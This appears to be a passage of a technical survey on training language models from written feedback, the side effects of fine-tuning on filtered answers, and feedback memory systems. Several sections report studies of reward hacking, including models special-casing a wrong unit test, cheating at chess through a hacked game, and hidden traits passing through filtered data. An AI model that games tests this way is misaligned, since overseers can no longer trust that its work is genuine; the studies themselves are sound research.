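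Two methods from 2023 established this idea with simpler labels. Chain of Hindsight turned human comparisons into short phrases and trained the model on sequences such as a summary marked as bad followed by one marked as good. SteerLM, from Nvidia, had a model rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, then trained the policy on answers preceded by their ratings. Users could then choose the ratings they wanted an answer to have.

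Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, extended this to free-form comments. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x),\; f \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, f)\big],$$

where $f$ is the comment that answer $y$ received. This is the SFT loss with the comment added to the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the best possible solution is

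$$\pi(y \mid x, f) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y).$$

If 10% of the policy's beach summaries mention the first date, and labellers call 80% of those complete but 5% of the others, then 64% of the summaries written for the comment "complete" will mention the date.

Running SFT only on the summaries that labellers called complete would lead to the same 64%. Conditioning can therefore beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning only if the model also learns something useful from the other comments. Luo and colleagues hope the model will combine what it learns from different comments. A model that has seen code described as "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" might write code that is both correct and fast, even if the training data contains almost no such code.

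The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, with GPT-5-nano writing the comments. The SFT stage above was followed by online rounds, which were also supervised. In these rounds, the model answered prompts that asked for praise, then trained on each answer paired with the comment that answer actually received.

| Training | Mathematics, average of five tests | General reasoning, average of three |
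|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Conditioning on comments | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Conditioning on comments, with online rounds | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Conditioning did slightly worse than filtering without the online rounds and matched GRPO with them. However, GRPO was optimising GPT-5-nano's scores here, and a verifier would have been the natural choice for mathematics. Conditioning's 0.3-point lead over GRPO also means little, because its 38.7% depended on making four updates per batch of samples and fell to 35.3% with one update.

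Luo and colleagues dropped problems on which all eight sampled answers were right or all were wrong, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise. Their claim that the method needs no scores or filtering is therefore too strong.

The model learned what the comments meant. On 500 competition problems, the model got 68.5% right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when the prompt contained a scathing comment. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%, and accuracy with that comment was only 53.9%.

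Praise can affect style as well as quality. In the online rounds, GPT-5-nano praised some answers for being concise, and training on those answers made the next ones even shorter. Average length fell steadily and the loss became unstable. Removing comments about length from the praise used in prompts fixed the problem. A developer can catch the same problem with other traits by tracking length, formatting and accuracy separately for each type of praise. Comments that change the style of the answers without improving accuracy should not be in the prompt.

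### The model as its own teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use a comment to find the tokens where an answer went wrong. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), runs the same model twice on an answer it has already written. The student sees only the prompt. The teacher also sees the comment. Neither writes anything new, and the loss measures how much their next-token predictions differ:

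$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

Training treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the other way round.

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. The probabilities below are invented.

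| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The comma receives most of the penalty because the answer should have ended there. The later tokens receive little because the teacher predicts each one from the text before it, and "wet" is a likely word after "YES, water is".

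The loss also covers tokens that the model didn't write. Suppose that, after "YES", the student gives a 35% chance to stopping and 5% to everything else, while the teacher gives 95% and 2%. The loss at that position is

$$0.60 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.03} + 0.35 \ln\frac{0.35}{0.95} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} \approx 1.49 \text{ nats}.$$

At "YES", it is about 0.003 nats if the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The update makes the comma less likely and stopping more likely, and barely changes the probability of "YES". GRPO would give every token in this answer, including the correct "YES", the same negative advantage if the other answers in its group had done better.

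The gradient of this loss is a policy gradient with the log ratios as the advantages. SDPO can therefore be described as either supervised distillation or reinforcement learning, although it needs no reward model. A developer can implement it by replacing the advantages in existing GRPO code.

Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 131 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. When another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher also received that solution. SDPO reached 48.8% on held-out tests for these problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. They also had the model write new answers using the feedback and trained it on the successful ones with SFT. This method, which is close to ILF, reached 42.7%.

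SDPO's lead over GRPO may be smaller than this suggests. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) ran both methods on the same benchmark and model and got 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. The two studies differ mostly in their GRPO results.

SDPO helps most clearly on problems that the model has never solved. Every GRPO advantage is zero on these problems, but with SDPO the model can still learn from error messages. On programming problems that the original model almost never solved in 64 attempts, Hübotter and colleagues found that updating the model after each failure produced a solution in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

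### Learning from users' replies

Chatbot users often give feedback without being asked, by pointing out errors or requesting a different tone. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies SDPO to these replies. The teacher receives the conversation and the user's next message, and the log ratios show which parts of the previous answer became less likely given that message.

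The training data came from 14,000 real conversations in WildFeedback, a public dataset of conversations selected because they contain replies with feedback. The conversations provided about 50,000 examples of an answer followed by a reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the data was not on-policy. The table shows results before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions) | IFEval (exact instructions) | Arena-Hard (mathematics and programming) |
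|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains were small, and the largest came with a loss on harder problems. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead of ones selected for their feedback, Qwen3-8B still improved to 50.7 on AlpacaEval but fell to 13.4 on Arena-Hard.

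The study has no baseline trained on rewards, so it doesn't show how learning from replies compares with RLHF. Its only trained comparison is SFT on the logged answers, which cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. This comparison is weak because the answers came from older models and users were often unhappy with them. Training on the same conversations with the replies shuffled would better show whether the content of the replies mattered.

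Individual examples suggest that it did. When a user asked for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative log ratios. When the user asked an unrelated arithmetic question, the log ratios were close to zero. Some unrelated replies produced slightly positive log ratios, so a change of subject can count as mild approval.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to suit one simulated user, who wanted short, casual summaries of Reddit posts written for beginners. After 50 replies, a judge with the same preferences chose the trained model's summaries over the original's more than 85% of the time. But the judge was told to consider only style and ignore factual accuracy, so a model could do well on this test while leaving out important details from the post. Feedback from real users could also train a model to flatter them or give unsafe answers, and Kleine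 Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish good feedback from bad.

### A comment applied too widely

A user who says "YES or NO only" is complaining about one answer. After training on that complaint, the model might become terse with people who want an explanation. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found that such over-generalisation was common, even when the comment was only put in the prompt and not used for training. With the earlier training methods they tested, the better a model followed a comment where it applied, the more its other answers changed.

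The C3PO method starts with a single comment, such as an instruction to answer Python coding questions with code alone. GPT-4 writes one set of prompts to which the comment applies and another set that only looks related. A third set comes from an existing dataset.

| Prompt | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | A request for a queue class in Python | The explanation disappears |
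| Near scope | A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular | No change |
| Out of scope | A question about the Haitian revolution | No change |

For in-scope prompts, the model answers and then revises its answer to follow the comment. DPO trains it to prefer the revision. For the other prompts, SFT trains it on its own original answers, so that they stay the same:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope}).$$

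Neither part uses a policy gradient. Stephan and colleagues report that models trained with C3PO followed comments about as well as models given the comments in the prompt, and over-generalised 30% less.

A model can also apply a comment too strongly where it does belong. In theory, DPO on these pairs leads to a policy proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{revised}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

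where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_{\text{revised}}$ is the distribution of its revisions. At $\beta = 1$, the policy matches the revisions. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common DPO setting, an answer that the comment made twice as likely gets a factor of 1,024, before rescaling. Real training stops well short of this, but it's a reason to check whether a request for shorter emails has produced one-line emails.

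The three kinds of prompt are also a good test for other methods. A developer can take a few dozen prompts of each kind and compare the model's answers before and after training. If the model has over-generalised, its answers to the near-scope prompts will change, often while its answers to the out-of-scope prompts still look fine.

### Combining comments with rewards

When a verifier or judge is available, written comments can supplement its rewards. The obvious way is to let the model answer, give it a comment, let it answer again, and run GRPO on both attempts. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that this improved second attempts, but first attempts were little better than with ordinary GRPO. The model had learned to use comments, but users won't normally supply them.

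RLTF-SD, the first of two proposed alternatives, trains the model to give its revised answer on the first attempt. Like ILF, it pairs each revised answer with the original prompt, but it is reinforcement learning because it weights each one by an advantage. The advantage is the revised answer's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is correct and all four revisions are. Subtracting the revisions' own average, as GRPO would, makes every advantage zero. With the first attempts' average, each revision has an advantage of 0.75, so the model still learns from its corrections.

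RLTF-SD also leaves out the importance weights that would correct for sampling the revisions from a different prompt, a shortcut much like ILF's. In Song and colleagues' tests, adding the weights made training less stable, even with limits on their size, which supports the shortcut in practice.

The second method, RLTF-FM, combines GRPO on both attempts with a supervised loss for predicting the comment. The reinforcement learning part uses only the rewards, and the supervised part uses only the comments.

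The tests used Llama 3.1 8B as the learner and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to write the comments. All these scores are for first attempts.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
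| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Both methods beat the reward-only baseline on every task, by a wide margin on the puzzles. But the comments came from a much larger model, so they may have passed on some of its ability. RLTF-SD did worse when the comments indicated only whether the answer was correct, so the rest of their content helped too. SFT on correct revisions, the version closest to ILF, also did worse than RLTF-SD on the two tasks where Song and colleagues compared them.

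Training a model only to predict comments does not seem to be enough. When Luo and colleagues trained their model only to write critiques, its average mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They used brief, general comments, and the method may work better with detailed ones.

### When the teacher misreads the comment

SDPO relies on the model's ability to use comments correctly. If the model can't, the teacher's predictions push the student in the wrong direction. This is more likely with weaker models, and Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

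The teacher's prompt also affects how well the student learns. In the programming experiment, showing the teacher the student's original attempt along with the feedback lowered the student's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. The teacher tended to repeat the attempt. When it wrote its own answers, 30% of them produced the same test output as the student's, compared with 10% when it hadn't seen the attempt. The student's predictions also became much less varied.

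An unstable teacher is another problem, because its weights change whenever the student's do. With no limit on how fast the teacher could change, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Freezing the teacher raised accuracy to 48.8%, and letting it change slowly raised it to as much as 50.6%.

Li and colleagues' method, variational policy distillation (VPD), trains the teacher as well. Adding up the log ratios over a whole answer gives

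$$s(y) = \log \frac{q(y \mid x, f)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

where $q$ is the teacher. A teacher that understands the comments should give correct answers a higher $s$ than wrong ones. VPD trains it to do so by minimising

$$-\log \sigma(\beta s - \delta) \;\text{ for correct answers}, \qquad -\log \sigma(\delta - \beta s) \;\text{ for wrong ones},$$

where $\delta$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of $\beta s$. This step is supervised classification, with a verifier supplying the labels. The student then trains on the SDPO loss, with five student updates for each teacher update. Rewards therefore reach the student only through the teacher.

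| Method | Programming, Qwen3-8B | Science, Qwen3-1.7B | Science, Qwen3-8B | Science, Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.6% | 69.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| SDPO | 47.3% | 66.3% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| VPD | 49.6% | 74.3% | 77.2% | 70.8% |

VPD's lead over SDPO in programming amounts to three problems out of 131. The science results are stronger, but the feedback there was a correct answer from the same group of samples rather than a written comment. When the model instead critiqued its own failed answers, VPD reached 78.1% with Qwen3-8B and SDPO reached 74.9%. VPD took 30% to 55% longer to run than SDPO.

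For either method, a shrinking average difference in $s$ between correct and wrong answers is a useful warning sign. If the difference approaches zero, the comments no longer help the teacher tell good answers from bad. In the programming experiment, it shrank quickly under SDPO and kept growing under VPD. A simpler check, as with ILF's refining model, is to test before training whether comments improve the model's second attempts.

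Training the teacher wasn't always enough to beat GRPO. When Li and colleagues started from a base model with no instruction training, SDPO's accuracy collapsed to almost zero, and VPD delayed the collapse but still finished behind GRPO. VPD also finished behind GRPO in mathematics, where GRPO reached 83.8% on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues suspect that base models can't understand the comments, and that imprecise comments keep a model from exploring other solutions in mathematics. Song and colleagues did beat GRPO in mathematics. They used different models and a much stronger commenter, but they also kept the reward in the student's own update, where it could counteract a misleading comment.

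## Side effects of training on approved answers

A filter controls which answers enter the training set, but fine-tuning on those answers changes the whole model. The model may get worse at tasks outside the dataset, lose variety, or pick up habits that the scorer doesn't measure. An evaluation that only measures what the scorer measures will miss these problems.

### Forgetting

Preference training can make a model lose some of its abilities, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, mainly using rejection-sampling fine-tuning, although the title refers to RLHF. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, then ran ten rounds of rejection sampling on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each round used 2,048 prompts and kept the best of 32 answers to each prompt.

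As the reward rose, scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tested only common sense, and only in the early rounds, would have seen no harm.

Stopping early reduced the forgetting but also gave up some of the reward. So did penalising changes to the weights, keeping predictions close to the old model's, and using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off than nearly all of these:

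$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the instruction-following model and $\theta$ is the model after preference training. Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$ and report that it reduced forgetting at no cost in reward. Taken literally, the formula then keeps 80% of the old weights, and it would be surprising if a fifth of the change preserved all of the reward. Trying several values is cheap, because averaging needs no further training.

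A refined version divides the layers into three groups and chooses a separate ratio for each. It improved two models with about 7 billion parameters each that other developers had trained with DPO.

| Model | Win rate over GPT-4 | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% → 9.3% | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3% → 66.6% | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3% → 66.4% | 38.1 → 38.7 |

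The gains are small but consistent. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores before preference training, so it doesn't show how much of the lost ability came back.

Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data is another common remedy, but it beat averaging only on reading comprehension, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining set being so large, at 1.2 trillion tokens, that any random sample of practical size misses most of what the model learned from it. A developer who knows which abilities matter could instead include data for those abilities, but the study didn't test this.

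### Less variety, longer answers

Even a perfect verifier can cause the loss of variety that Zeng and colleagues measured on MATH. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and one gives the right answer 90% of the time and the other 60%. The more accurate method then supplies 60% of the approved answers. If training changes how often the model chooses each method but not how well it uses them, the odds in favour of the more accurate one grow by half every round.

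Sampling at a low temperature makes a model's answers less varied, even with no filter. Suppose a model starts its answers with one of two equally good words and, at a temperature of 1, chooses the first 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, it chooses that word 64% of the time, and a model trained on those samples starts the next round at 64%.

| Rounds | Share using the more accurate method | Share starting with the more common word |
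|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 77% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 9 | 97% | Nearly 100% |

In the first example, accuracy rises from 75% to 89% over nine rounds, so the usual evaluation shows only improvement. The loss is on problems that only the neglected method can solve, so it shows up in coverage.

Answer length can build up in a similar way. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt, and $\rho$ the correlation between length and score. If scores are roughly normal and length rises in a straight line with them, choosing the best of $n$ answers increases the average length by

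$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.07 for 32. With 200-word answers, a standard deviation of 60 words and a correlation of 0.3, best-of-16 adds 32 words. Five rounds would take the average to about 360 words if the model imitated the winners perfectly and the correlation and spread stayed the same. A developer can estimate the effect from the scored samples before training on them.

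Real increases in answer length can be large. Hu and colleagues' largest model wrote answers 73% longer after training, though part of that training was DPO. Some tasks need longer answers, so the useful test is whether judges still prefer the new model's answers when both models' answers are about the same length. A sudden drop in length is also a warning. In Lin and colleagues' PPO runs, it was a sign that the model had started refusing prompts or leaving sentences unfinished.

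### Traits that the filter can't see

Cloud and colleagues described a stranger side effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it to love a particular animal. They then had the model continue lists of random numbers and filtered out every completion that contained anything but numbers. When they trained another copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, it often named that animal when asked for its favourite.

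The original study of subliminal learning found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open ones, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The teacher and student models normally need to share a base model. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

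Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this condition in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The system prompt shifts the first model's internal activations in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A copy that learns to predict those numbers acquires much the same shift, and so acquires the preference too. The same numbers don't correspond to the same direction in a different model. When the researchers removed the direction from the first model's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

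Their experiments reproduced subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also reports it in Qwen2.5-7B. But Nief and colleagues didn't find it in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found meaningful transfer from system prompts in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. Most demonstrations also use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

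Nief and colleagues raise the main objection, arguing that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. They found it was strongest for adapters of intermediate rank (the rank limits how many directions the weight change can take) and vanished when they trained all the weights. However, they used the same learning rate for every rank. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists, a model with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a model with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

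This is good evidence that LoRA isn't necessary. But Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result. They also found that penalties on weight changes could strengthen the transfer. Lin and colleagues tested LoRA and weight penalties, among other remedies for forgetting, so a developer who uses them to protect old abilities may make hidden traits more likely to spread.

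The system prompt used for testing can also hide the effect. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from a copy of it that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. When they tested the trained model with the same system prompt, 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default system prompt.

### From random numbers to ordinary answers

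Developers rarely train chatbots on random numbers, so experiments with ordinary answers are more relevant. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer general instructions. They removed prompts and answers containing words related to counting letters or spelling, and used ordinary SFT to train a copy of the original model on 11,000 of the remaining answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers trained only the attention weights of both models. A copy trained on the original model's own answers scored 26.6%, so the improvement came from something in the letter-counting model's answers.

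A tendency to cheat transferred too. The researchers steered a model to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win was to hack the game. A copy trained on 100,000 number lists from the steered model tried to hack 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for copies trained on lists from control models. This is weaker evidence about rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because the copy learned from the steered model's probabilities for up to 32 tokens at each position, which provide much more information than the written answers used in SFT.

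Selection can introduce a bias even when the text comes from an existing dataset. Feng and colleagues tested logit-linear selection, which starts with pairs of chosen and rejected answers and keeps those where adding a system prompt about loving owls most increases the model's relative preference for the chosen answer. Training on those pairs with DPO can make a model more likely to mention owls in unrelated stories. A normal reward model doesn't select answers this way, but the result suggests that its biases could reach the policy through choices that each look harmless.

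Self-training always meets the shared-model condition, because the model that writes the answers and the model trained on them come from the same base model. This is a concern mainly when the model writing the answers has a trait, from a system prompt or earlier training, that the developer doesn't want to pass on. Restarting from the base model each round may not remove the trait, because the base model then trains on answers written by a later version of itself.

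### A reward hacker trained on clean answers

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) made a model reward hack more by training it only on answers that didn't. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems whose prompts included tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by including a special case for the wrong one.

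A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding special cases, and 28% of its answers did so. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, used a language-model judge to select answers that didn't hack the tests, and checked the results by hand. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples with the system prompt removed.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked the tests more often than the original model did. Keeping the system prompt during training lowered the hack rate. The increase seems to come from the reasoning before each program. The model mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct function anyway. With 200 tokens of reasoning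 and 30 of code, the reasoning accounts for 87% of the terms in the SFT loss. Training therefore teaches the model to think about special cases even though the final program has none.

The same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which often hacked the tests before training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Since the effect appeared across different models, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning can't fully explain it.

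Commenters on the post pointed out that nobody had trained a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning, and several expected that doing so would remove most of the effect. Others suspected that the judge had missed some hacks. Azarbal had found two or three during the manual check and removed them, and a multiple-choice version that needed no judge gave a similar result. The labels also covered only hacking, not correctness. One of ten randomly chosen examples in the post, a function that counts the swaps needed to sort a list of ones and zeros, is wrong. It returns 0 for the list 1, 0, which needs one swap.

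Azarbal and colleagues tested only this programming task and its multiple-choice variant, and they don't think the effect explains reward hacking in leading models today. The effect is still relevant to ILF, which also generates answers with extra text in the prompt and then removes that text for training. If a comment makes the refining model reason about pleasing the grader, the policy may learn to reason this way without any comment.

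### Is filtering safer than reinforcement learning?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a safety advantage because people can read the training set before the model trains on it. In reinforcement learning, reviewers usually see a bad answer only after the model has learned from it. One round of Lin and colleagues' training produced 2,048 answers for the training set, which a person could read in about 34 hours at a minute each.

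Larger datasets require sampling. If 1% of the answers have a visible fault, a random sample of 300 will include at least one faulty answer 95% of the time. Finding none is reassuring, but even 1% of a dataset the size of DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning examples would be 6,000 faulty answers.

Reading the examples also helps only when the fault is visible. Nobody could spot a love of cats in a list of numbers, and Azarbal saw nothing wrong with seven of ten randomly chosen examples from the hacking experiment. Faults may be easier to see in ordinary prose. In a related experiment, a model answered general instructions after being told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and a filter removed answers that showed the preference. Feng and colleagues note that people and language-model judges could often still detect it in the remaining answers.

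Reviewers also need information that the scorer didn't have. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that, in reinforcement learning with a verifier, the share of hacks can grow unnoticed while rewards rise. Even with a complete record of the answers, verdicts and gradients, reviewers can't tell which approved answers are wrong, because the same record is consistent with different answers being correct. A filtered dataset has the same problem if the filter's verdict is the only evidence of quality. An independent test or a careful reader can supply the missing information.

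Another advantage is the limited pressure on the scorer, but this advantage weakens with repetition. Best-of-32 moves the distribution at most 2.5 nats from the model it samples. Ten rounds of perfect imitation would raise that limit to about 34 nats, still well below the 193 nats in Xu and colleagues' PPO run without a KL penalty, though most PPO runs include one. The limit applies only to ideal imitation on the training prompts, so it doesn't cover translation or how the model behaves when it has a chance to cheat.

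Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer doesn't check the model's reasons either. Turner sees the hacking experiment as evidence that rewards reinforce whatever reasoning came before them. But reinforcement learning also makes failed attempts less likely. Suppose reasoning about special cases leads to a hack half the time, and the verifier catches every hack. Reinforcement learning would discourage that reasoning half the time and encourage it the other half, while SFT on the approved answers would only encourage it. Reinforcement learning loses this advantage if the verifier approves the hacks.

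Filtering is therefore easier to inspect and to stop between rounds, which makes it the safer choice when someone inspects the results. Without that inspection, a clean training set is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Checks before release

1. Compare the new model with the starting model on abilities that the training data didn't cover. If scores have fallen, try averaging the weights at several ratios.
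2. Sample at least 16 answers to each of a few hundred new prompts. Compare coverage, variety and length with the previous round.
3. Read at least 300 random training examples, including the reasoning, and run an independent check of correctness where possible.
4. Record which model and which system prompt produced each answer. Treat answers as suspect if the prompt encouraged behaviour that the final model shouldn't have.
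5. Give the model tasks where it could cheat and compare its cheating rate with the starting model's. Use both the training system prompt and the ones that users will encounter.
6. Repeat these tests on the control model trained on unselected answers.

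## Storing feedback and retrieving it when the model answers

Fine-tuning has side effects because it changes the model's weights. A feedback memory changes only the prompt, so it adapts the model's behavior after training. If the search finds no stored correction, the model answers as it would have without the memory.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Detect that an answer was wrong, usually from the user's reply.
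2. Write an entry describing what to do differently.
3. Choose a key, which is the text that the program will compare with later requests.
4. When a new request arrives, retrieve the entry with the most similar key.
5. Decide whether that entry applies.
6. If it does, add it to the prompt and let the model answer.

### Writing an entry and choosing its key

Corrections are easy to miss because they can look like passing remarks, as in the example "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts" from *Decision Context* (2026). A language model can check every reply for corrections, but it also has to separate lasting ones from one-off instructions such as "make this one shorter". *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that applies one-off instructions to the current task and keeps them out of the permanent store. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system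 that does the same for coding agents and doesn't activate a rule if its meaning or scope is unclear.

The wording of an entry determines how widely the program can reuse it. A labeller's comment on the beach summary, "Leaves out that this is his first date", is useless for the next post. "When someone asks for advice, say what is unusual about their situation" could help with hundreds of posts, but writing it requires guessing what the labeller meant. The rewritten entry must also keep any conditions in the original comment. If a user wants formal language "for enterprise clients", an entry without those words will make every email formal.

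A good key for stored feedback is similar across requests that need the same correction. The simplest key is the request that the model answered badly. The faulty answer can work better as a key when the same mistake appears in answers to very different requests. A short description of the mistake can also be the key, but a program then has to predict the mistake before it can search.

### FBNet: general advice and specific repairs

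Two systems from 2021 and 2022 established this procedure. Their results are dated because the models were much weaker than current ones, but they are still useful as worked examples.

Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, built the first, FBNet. Its base model writes scripts, which are ordered lists of steps for reaching a goal. In one script for seeing an alligator, the model allowed "drive to the zoo" and "get in car" to happen in either order. A user's feedback was "Get in a car before driving", which also applies to a trip to the station. To get general advice like this, the researchers asked crowdworkers to explain each error as they would to a five-year-old.

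General advice doesn't specify which line of a script to change. FBNet therefore has a second model, the corrector, which reads the faulty script and the advice and writes an edit, such as "remove this step" or "swap these two steps". A simple program then applies the edit. Tandon and colleagues trained the corrector on 843 examples and left the base model unchanged. The memory stores each faulty script as a key and the advice as its value. When the base model writes a new script, the program looks for a stored script with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. (Cosine similarity measures how closely the embeddings of two texts point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same.)

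In the first test, Tandon and colleagues gave the corrector the right advice without making it search. It produced exactly the expected edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a corrector trained without advice. They summarise the improvement in repairing errors as up to 30 points. Exact matching also counts acceptable edits as failures if they are worded differently. This was true of about half of the 50 failures they read, which would put the true success rate near 70%.

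The second test measured whether stored advice helped with new scripts. The researchers made a variant of each of 72 test scripts that needed the same repair, for example by changing a bus to a train. They then shuffled the variants in with the originals and let the memory grow as FBNet processed them.

| Advice given to the corrector | Exactly right edits |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9% |
| Retrieved from memory | 16.7% |
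| The right advice, given directly | 22.2% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement on unseen examples as up to 7 points, but the improvement in these figures is nearly 10. The setting was favourable because every variant had a matching original in the data, while a real user's request may not have one.

Tandon and colleagues also gave the corrector advice written for a different script. Its success rate fell to 3%, almost the same as the 3.5% it reached without feedback. Irrelevant advice therefore removed the whole benefit, so the quality of the search matters a great deal. They conclude that irrelevant feedback is worse than none, but the difference is too small to show that.

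### MemPrompt: correcting the model's understanding

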